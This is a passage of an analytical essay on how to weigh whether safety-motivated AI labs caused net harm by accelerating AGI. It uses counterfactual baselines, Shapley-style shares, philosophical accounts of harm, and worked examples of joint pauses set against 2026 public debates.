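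These conditions work well for splitting a bill, such as compensation that three companies owe together, but much less well for deciding what to do. Suppose the leaders of one of the three labs are considering closing it, which would end safety research they value as much as a five-month delay. The lab's share of 8 months makes closing look worthwhile, but if the other labs carry on, closing delays AGI by only 2 months. A co-founder can make the opposite mistake. If staying would bring benefits worth a 15-month delay, the founder's share of 12 months makes staying look worthwhile, even though leaving at the start would have prevented the whole 24-month speed-up.

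A share of 8 months would be the right forecast for someone who thought it equally likely that none, one or two of the other labs would exist, since (18 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 8. But Anthropic's founders could see in 2021 that OpenAI and DeepMind existed, so they had no reason to give equal weight to a world in which neither did.

A lab's share also depends on which contributors we count. Suppose OpenAI's 24 months of acceleration required Microsoft's money and Nvidia's chips, with no substitute for either. OpenAI's share is 24 months if we count it alone, 12 if we add Microsoft, and 8 if we also add Nvidia. Its marginal effect is 24 months in all three cases. A lab could therefore shrink its share just by naming more suppliers.

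The Shapley value averages over some orders that could never have happened. In the example with OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives OpenAI 14 months and Anthropic 2, because half the weight goes to an order in which Anthropic comes first and adds nothing. The historical order alone gives OpenAI 12 months and Anthropic 4. The calculation also requires a prediction for every combination of labs, and few people have a well-founded estimate for even one. Three labs have eight combinations, including the one with no labs, and ten have 1,024.

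### Harm when a rival was waiting

Critics of the labs usually want to know who is to blame as well as how many months each lab contributed. Blame often depends on harm, and the most popular philosophical account of harm is counterfactual, meaning that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this account to the labs requires assuming that people are worse off if AGI comes sooner, which the critics believe but many others dispute.

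The counterfactual account has trouble with pre-emption, in which one harmful act prevents another that would have been at least as bad. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, describes two rival gangsters with orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would have done it otherwise. Since the politician would have died anyway, the account implies that the killer did not harm him.

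Suppose Lab A brings AGI forward by 24 months, but Lab B would have done the same on the same date if Lab A had not. Lab A is then perfectly replaceable, and on the counterfactual account it has harmed nobody. Philosophers have tried several ways of avoiding such verdicts. How these work depends on whether Lab B was also building AGI or was only ready to start.

In a book from the 1980s, Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed the victim. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes the victim worse off, but together they do. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

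This approach works well if both labs were building AGI, because Lab A then belongs to a pair that together sped up AGI by 24 months. It works less well if Lab B was only waiting, because Lab B then did nothing that we could add to Lab A's act. There can also be more than one smallest group. In the case with three labs, any two could have delayed AGI by 6 months by staying out, so there are three smallest groups for that delay and no reason to prefer one.

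Parfit later withdrew the idea in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), which argues that we never need to appeal to what people do together. Individuals make the decisions, and whether they deserve blame depends on what they intended and had reason to believe. A shooter who doesn't know about the other shooter is as guilty as any murderer. Similarly, founders who had no good evidence of a rival aren't excused if one later turns out to have existed.

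The draft also discusses shooters who agree beforehand that both will fire. When they agree, the death is not yet overdetermined, and each makes the other more likely to shoot. This is relevant to a lab that helped start a race. If Lab B began building AGI because Lab A did, Lab A's founders can't point to Lab B's work to show that their own made no difference.

Immerman's own account compares an act with the agent doing nothing. In his example, a basketball coach chokes a philosopher but, without anger management, would have dismembered him. On this account, the choking harms the philosopher because he would have been better off if the coach had left him alone.

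Immerman's account rules out excuses based on what the same person would otherwise have done. Anthropic's founders might argue that if they had not started a company, they would have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its research just as much. That is irrelevant on this account, which compares what they did with a world in which they did no such work anywhere. But the account does not rule out the excuse that someone else would have done it. If Lab B would have built AGI without Lab A, the account implies that Lab A has harmed nobody. Immerman accepts the same result for the gangster.

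When several agents are involved, Immerman suggests also asking whether their acts were harmful as a set, by imagining that none of them had acted. By this test, the three labs' acts are harmful together, but he leaves open whether each act is harmful and how to divide the harm among the labs.

Immerman argues in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that a good baseline holds external factors constant, which helps us decide which rivals to keep in the comparison. When we judge a medical treatment, we should keep the disease the patient already had, but not a second illness that the treatment caused. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is external to OpenAI, which didn't exist yet, so it stays in the baseline. The "code red" at Google after ChatGPT is more like the second illness, so we should remove it along with ChatGPT.

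Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that judging harm by comparison with doing nothing fails when someone does several things at once. Labs often do this. A lab that trains a larger model while publishing safety research would do neither if it did nothing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training run.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern formally define harm for use with autonomous systems. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both a stated default and the outcome some alternative event would have caused. One of their examples is a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

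Their definition can count the bombing as a cause of the deaths because it lets us hold other actual facts fixed. The rebels did not kill the refugees, so if we keep that fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees survive. Similarly, a Lab B that was only waiting did not build AGI. If we keep that fixed, Lab A caused the loss of 24 months, and it harmed people if the resulting date was worse for them than the default. Of the repairs considered here, this one goes furthest towards blaming a lab whose substitute was idle.

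The result is different if Lab B was also building AGI, because removing Lab A while holding Lab B's conduct fixed then leaves AGI just as early. Lab A is only part of a cause that includes both labs. In the case with three active labs, each lab individually still causes AGI to come 2 months earlier, but it causes the 24-month speedup only together with the other two.

The definition leaves the choice of default to the user. A critic might choose the date by which people would have been ready for AGI, and a defender might choose the date on which ordinary companies would have built it. If AGI came after the defender's date but before the critic's, the same lab could count as harmful under the critic's default but not under the defender's. Beckers and colleagues regard such disagreement as a strength of the definition because it shows what the two sides are arguing about, though it doesn't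 settle which default is right.

**Grouping the relevant alternatives.** Suppose Jill punches Jack and ruins his film career, but would otherwise have shot him dead. If we compare the punch with what she would have done instead, it didn't harm him. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, blames this result on the comparison. He groups Jill's options into those that leave Jack close enough to the best outcome she could have given him and those that don't. Leaving him alone is in the first group, and punching and shooting him are in the second, so on this account the punch harms him.

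A lab that publishes its training methods therefore can't excuse itself by saying it would otherwise have released the whole model. If keeping both the methods and the model private was the only option close to the best available, publishing either belongs to the worse group. But Thieme's account so far covers only a single agent's options and leaves cases with several agents to future work. If Lab B would build AGI on the same date whatever Lab A did, and nothing else about the outcome changed, all of Lab A's options would leave people equally well off and would count as neutral under that account.

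Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues against holding fixed what else an agent would freely choose to do. Extending this to rivals, who also choose freely, would need a separate argument, because Lab A controls its own choices in a way that it doesn't control Lab B's.

A newer criticism applies to every account that relies on what would have happened otherwise. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reports an argument by Adam Wingårdh, a PhD student there, that such accounts fail in most ordinary cases of harm, not just in strange ones where another attacker was waiting. Wingårdh claims that in most cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski had raised a related worry in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), that if physical processes involve chance, an event's value for someone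 could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial, unless we may ignore freakish possibilities.

There is plausibly no exact date on which AGI would have arrived without OpenAI, so this criticism applies well to the labs. It is another reason to report an average over several possible outcomes. But blaming a lab based on such an average means blaming it for making early AGI more likely, which is closer to blaming a driver for recklessness than for a particular crash.

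### When the labs could stop together

Calculating a lab's marginal effect means assuming that the other labs would act the same way whatever it does. That assumption is reasonable for a founder deciding alone, but less so for labs that talk to and watch each other. When one of these labs says "others will build it," it is partly making a claim about choices it can influence.

Leading labs were openly discussing such influence by mid-2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It also says that each company is under intense pressure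 "not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which doesn't call for a slowdown now.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming regardless depends partly on what OpenAI and Google do, and their leaders can make the same argument about Anthropic.

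The three-lab example shows how much this can matter. Imagine that the whole effect still lies in the future and the labs can prevent it by stopping:

| Labs that stop | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| One | 2 months |
| Two | 6 months |
| All three | 24 months |

A lab that stops delays AGI by 2 months if the other two continue, and by 24 months if both follow. If there is a 10% chance that both follow, and otherwise neither does, the expected delay is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24 = 4.2 months, more than twice the delay from stopping alone.

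Parfit's 1988 draft helps explain when a lab should take that chance. If an attempt might succeed and does no harm when nobody else joins in, each person should try, however unlikely it is that enough others will. If trying alone makes things worse, each person first needs to judge what the others will do. Parfit notes that even a small loss can make an otherwise harmless attempt do harm when nobody joins in.

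For a lab, the cost might be the safety research it gives up by closing. If this is again worth a five-month delay, stopping alone pays only when the expected delay exceeds 5 months. With *r* as the chance that both others follow, that means

2 + 22*r* > 5

so *r* has to be above about 14%. A lab that puts the chance at 5% has a sound reason to carry on, but it doesn't follow that the lab can do nothing about the others. It could offer to stop if they do. An offer that raised the chance of a joint stop by five percentage points would add 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months of expected delay, and the lab could keep working until the others accepted.

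The group is therefore the right unit when its members could reach an agreement or would respond to one another's exit. Whether either condition holds depends on the date. In 2010 DeepMind had no other safety-motivated lab to make an agreement with. By 2015 negotiation was possible, since Musk had attended DeepMind's safety board meeting before he backed OpenAI. Altman treated Google's conduct as fixed when he argued that Google would build AGI anyway. At least one of OpenAI's founders was then in a position to try to influence Google, though it might not have listened.

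The main reply is that coordination may well fail, and a lab that acts as if it had succeeded could make matters worse. Some of the obstacles are outside the labs' control. Axios reports fears that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, and estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Even according to the statement, the necessary technical and governance tools don't exist yet.

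Support inside the companies is also hard to judge. In a count reproduced by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

A developer outside the agreement could undo much of its effect. If there is a 50% chance that such a developer steps in and cuts the delay from 24 months to 6, a joint stop by the three labs gains 15 months on average. That is still far more than the 2 months from stopping alone, but only if the agreement holds. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) includes a request that the labs negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Such a framework would make it harder for one lab to keep racing in secret while the others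 slowed down.

A low chance of success is a fair defence for a lab that has tried to raise it, but a weaker one for a lab that cites its rivals' determination while giving them new reasons to hurry. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it hoped people would see as a step towards AGI.

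## Reaching a verdict with one baseline throughout

Besides changing the date of AGI, the safety-motivated labs did safety research and made some competitors pay more attention to risk. To decide whether the labs did more harm than good, we have to weigh these effects against the acceleration, using the same baseline for both. If we measure the acceleration against a world without the labs, we must measure the safety work against that world too.

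Defenders of the labs break this rule when they discount only the harm. If others would soon have invented RLHF, for example, the labs lose most of the credit for it along with most of the blame. Critics make the opposite mistake when they blame the labs for ChatGPT but assume that others would have done the same safety research anyway.

### Blame and credit for the safety movement

The clearest statement of the rule comes from a March 2026 LessWrong exchange under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). The post, by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, encourages more people to recruit and train others to work on AI risk. One commenter objected that such efforts had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that if the labs are counted among its effects, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good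 so far.

Habryka replied that this was plausible but not obvious. He wrote that people who blame capacity-building for all the labs "also need to count the benefits as broadly". The benefits he listed included the community's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons. He also thought the community was one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He wrote that these benefits possibly outweighed the harm from the labs' acceleration. Another participant agreed, and expected that with slower AI progress, people would have faced the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

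Habryka had written in 2023 that he would feel better about a world without the three labs. The two views are compatible because they involve different removals, as an invented example shows:

- Without the labs, AGI comes 36 months later, but the world loses safety work worth 12 months of delay. The labs did net harm of 24 months.
- Without the whole safety movement, AGI comes only 24 months later, because somebody would have started one of the labs anyway. The world loses safety work and public concern worth 30 months. The movement did net good of 6 months.

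Someone who accepts these numbers can regret the labs and still be glad the movement existed, but they can't use the 30 months credited to the movement to defend the labs.

Critics of the labs can therefore accept Habryka's rule and reply that much of the good would have happened without the labs. A survey Bergal describes gives this some support. In 2023, her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. None of the three labs is among the common answers she lists. The sample was far from random, though, and the answers mostly reflect the years before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI.

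Other critics dispute the amounts. One argues that scaling up GPT and founding Anthropic each brought AGI so much closer that nothing else the people involved did could make up for it. This critic sees no breakthrough in their safety research that could justify the speed-up. The argument follows the rule, since it considers both the speed-up and the safety research, but it depends on an estimate of the acceleration that many people would reject.

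People in the same thread also tried counting researchers instead of months. In one invented example, 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a training programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and said that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8:1.

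Such counts are reasonable for ordinary employees, but they give everyone the same weight. A programme that produces eight safety researchers and one engineer has probably done good, but that is much less clear if the engineer founds the next OpenAI. AGI can also arrive earlier even if the ratio improves, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers still speed up the field.

### One calculation for each baseline

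The following table shows the same subtraction for all four baselines, using invented numbers. The "safety work lost" column shows how many months of delay someone would give up to keep the work.

| Baseline | Delay to AGI | Safety work lost | Net harm from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly academic field | 120 months | 12 months | 108 months |
| No safety-motivated labs | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |
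| Google monopoly | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Other founders | 2 months | 12 months | −10 months (a net benefit) |

Two people could therefore agree on every number here and still reach opposite verdicts.

The rows also differ in what they count. The academic row includes harm from corporate investment, while the Google monopoly row covers only OpenAI and the companies that grew out of it. DeepMind's safety team still exists in the Google monopoly scenario, so less safety work is lost. The bottom row assumes that founders who didn't fear AGI would have done none of the labs' safety work. If they had done half of it, the net benefit would be 4 months instead of 10.

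Mixing two rows can reverse the verdict. Suppose someone asks whether the world would be better off without any safety-motivated labs. A defender answers that other people would have built the same models almost as soon, so counts only 2 months of delay. The defender then credits the labs with 12 months of safety work and reports a net benefit of 10 months. With the baseline in the question, the table gives a net harm of 24 months. The mistake is hard to notice because the safety work is worth 12 months in both rows.

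Even with one baseline throughout, the verdict depends on the estimated delay. If AGI would have arrived only 6 months later without safety-motivated labs, instead of 36, the labs have a net benefit of 6 months. The verdict changes at a delay of 12 months, and people's actual guesses fall on both sides of that figure, so it is useful to report this threshold along with the verdict. Anyone who averages over several possible outcomes should also use the same probabilities for the delay and for the safety work.

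### What a month of delay is worth

The table treats every month of delay as equally valuable, but a month without AGI helps people prepare only if somebody uses it. Let *D* be the delay in months and *S* the safety work lost, measured in months of preparation at the actual pace. Let *q* be how much useful preparation happens in each extra month, compared with a month in actual history. Then

net harm = *q* × *D* − *S*

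The table assumes that *q* is 1. If the extra months are only a quarter as useful, the 36 months of delay without safety-motivated labs bring as much preparation as 9 actual months. The world without those labs still loses 12 months' worth of safety work, so the labs have a net benefit of 3 months. Against the Google monopoly baseline, the labs go from a net harm of 12 months to a net benefit of 1.5. The verdict changes when *q* is one third for both baselines. *S* covers safety work lost before the actual date of AGI and *q* covers only the months added after it, so the missing work isn't counted twice.

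The value of *q* depends on what kind of preparation matters. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that researchers can do some of the most useful alignment work with AI systems that are almost superintelligent, so in *Against SURA* (2026) he wants careful companies to save any lead for the last moment. If he is right, three extra years with weak models in the 2010s might be worth less than a few extra months at the end.

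Laws take a long time to pass, however capable the models are. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress may need to act. Legislators need time between the first convincing warning and AGI, and delaying AGI doesn't always give them more. Suppose that without the labs, a chatbot as good as ChatGPT appears three years later but AGI only one year later, because latecomers catch up quickly. Legislators who wait for that chatbot before acting would then have two fewer years before AGI.

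Delay can also do harm. Amodei says he went into AI because he hoped it would speed up medical research, and someone who expects AGI to cure diseases will count the people who die before it arrives. Including those deaths makes the labs look better against all four baselines, most of all against the academic one, which has the longest delay.

### Founding a lab and keeping it open

Founding a lab and continuing it in 2026 have different divergence dates, so they need separate calculations. Suppose a lab started in 2021, and without it AGI would have come 24 months later, partly because its rivals would have felt less pressure. If its safety work offsets 12 of those months, founding it did net harm equal to 12 months of acceleration.

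By 2026 the rivals have money, chips and experienced staff, and they will keep most of their speed if the lab closes. Suppose closing would delay AGI by 2 months but give up future safety work worth as much as 5 months of delay. Continuing then has a net benefit of 3 months, so the founders' successors would be right to keep the lab open even though the founders were wrong to start it.

Each side can be tempted to use the figure for the wrong decision. The founders can't defend starting the lab in 2021 by saying that closing it now would gain only 2 months, because the lab helped create the rivals that make that figure so small. Critics would also be wrong to expect closing it now to gain the 24 months at stake in the founding decision. Founders who foresee that rivals will make closing look pointless every year should count the effects of all those years when deciding whether to start.

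Much of the public argument in late 2026 was about whether safety-minded AI companies should stay in the race. Alexander criticised what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that such a company should stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He wants careful companies to stay ahead in case neither happens.

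The possible benefit of staying ahead depends on the size of the lead. The LessWrong user CA23 (2026) expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will end up with less than a month to spend on alignment research. Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan is equivalent to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. If several companies think this way, each adds to the others' reasons for hurrying.

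The former OpenAI researcher Geoffrey Irving objected that Alexander had chosen a weak alternative to continuing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. In the earlier three-lab example, closing a lab for good gave up safety research worth 5 months of delay, so it paid only if there was at least a 14% chance that both other labs would follow. Suppose Irving's pause costs the equivalent of 1 month and, if nobody follows, delays AGI by half a month. With *r* as the chance that both others follow, and 24 months as the delay if they do, the pause is worthwhile when

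0.5 × (1 − *r*) + 24*r* > 1

which requires *r* to be only a little over 2%. So continuing can look right compared with closing and wrong compared with a temporary pause. Irving admits that a conditional pause isn't always easier to get, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

With so many uncertain numbers, the verdict also depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places it on people who keep building something that might kill everyone. On that view, an estimated net benefit of 3 months that could easily be a net harm does not justify continuing.

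### Public arguments and their baselines

In its constitution for its AI model, Claude, Anthropic explains why it builds a technology it fears. According to *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (Padmanabhan, 2026), the company believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and concludes that safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful rivals.

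The premise removes one company and keeps the others, but the conclusion is about safety-focused developers as a group. In the three-lab example, the premise held fairly well for each lab, since removing one caused a delay of only 2 months, but it failed for the group, whose removal caused a delay of 24 months. The premise also doesn't specify when powerful AI would come, and neither did Altman's 2015 email to Musk. The reference to less careful rivals changes the baseline again, to a world where other people run the leading labs. The argument is much stronger as a reason for Anthropic to continue in 2026 than as a defence of founding it in 2021, when fewer companies were trying to build AGI.

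In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over nine things, including $500 billion in computing deals and the end of its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei answered with a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the list also included support for California's AI safety law and strong safeguards against biological weapons.

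Most of these examples compare Anthropic with a greedier version of itself. That is a fair way to judge its conduct, and the four-month delay clearly counts in its favour by that baseline. However, Mythos would not exist in a world without Anthropic. The delay reduced the company's own effect on speed, but we can't conclude from it that the company slowed the field.

The next month, Amodei (2026) named a different baseline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying the aim was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which "we didn't exist". For this baseline, the important evidence is how other companies changed because of Anthropic. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is a plausible way to influence rivals,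 but he is describing his own company's success.

Evidence from published policies is also hard to interpret. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that pressure from regulators could explain why several companies adopted similar safety frameworks. Meta published one 17 months after Anthropic, a long delay if the companies were racing. Even so, CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, believes it has probably improved some competitors' practices.

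Amodei also concedes that, although a leading company has more influence on its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Estimates of Anthropic's benefit and harm therefore have to assume the same competitive position. A defender can't credit it with a leader's influence while counting only the small acceleration that a follower would cause.

Most of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a letter against Anthropic, needs no baseline. The signatories say that Anthropic races to build an AI it warns about, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is "not a safe AI company". Readers can check these charges without estimating when AGI would have arrived without Anthropic, by comparing the company's actions with its statements, its past promises and some standard of safety.

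This helps explain how people with opposite views could sign it. The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI progress. They are unlikely to agree on whether an earlier AGI is bad. But the letter ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, and whether that would reduce the danger depends on what Anthropic's rivals would do next. Anyone who cites the letter as evidence that Anthropic brought AGI closer is adding a claim the signatories didn't make.

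Soares (2026) went further the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, criticising AI leaders who say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. He isn't sure what someone in that position should do, but he argues that anyone who makes this excuse must do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". This criticism is also about conduct, but it matters for the baseline because rivals' plans aren't fixed.

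A before-and-after comparison can also be mistaken for a counterfactual. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That finding is relevant to whether Anthropic follows its own advice to slow down, but it doesn't show how fast AI would be advancing without Anthropic, since the whole field may have sped up for other reasons.

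American officials and company leaders often argue that the United States can't stop developing AI because China would continue. Amodei similarly argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI with an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But he also wants democracies to slow down together and seek agreement with China on safety.

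The argument's baseline is a world without a whole country's AI industry, or at least its leading companies, so it does little to show that one lab must continue. If Anthropic alone stopped, the United States would at first lose less than a month of its lead over China, provided that Anthropic's nearest competitor is American and CA23 is right that Anthropic leads it by less than a month. The United States could lose more later if the remaining companies felt less pressure.

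The appeal to China is also about who is ahead, not about when AGI arrives. Suppose the United States reaches AGI in 2030 and China in 2031. Without the safety-motivated labs, the dates might have been 2032 and 2033. The American lead would have been the same, and both countries would have had two more years to prepare. The appeal to China is an especially weak defence of founding OpenAI and Anthropic, because China's rush to build enormous models came after ChatGPT.

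Even for 2026, the argument needs more detail than it usually gets. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it leads in, by how much, and how that lead would turn into military power. He also asks why Americans would still control an AI strong enough to make every other advantage irrelevant.

### A checklist for a verdict

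- State what you remove and from what date, and judge founding a lab separately from continuing to run it.
- Remove the same thing when you count the safety work as when you count the acceleration.
- If a substitute would have built the same models, ask how much of the same safety work it would have done.
- Say who would have used the extra months, and for what.
- Report how short the delay would have to be for the verdict to change.
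- When judging whether to continue, include a temporary or joint pause among the alternatives.
- Check whether the claim needs a baseline at all. A broken promise doesn't, but "they made us less safe" does.
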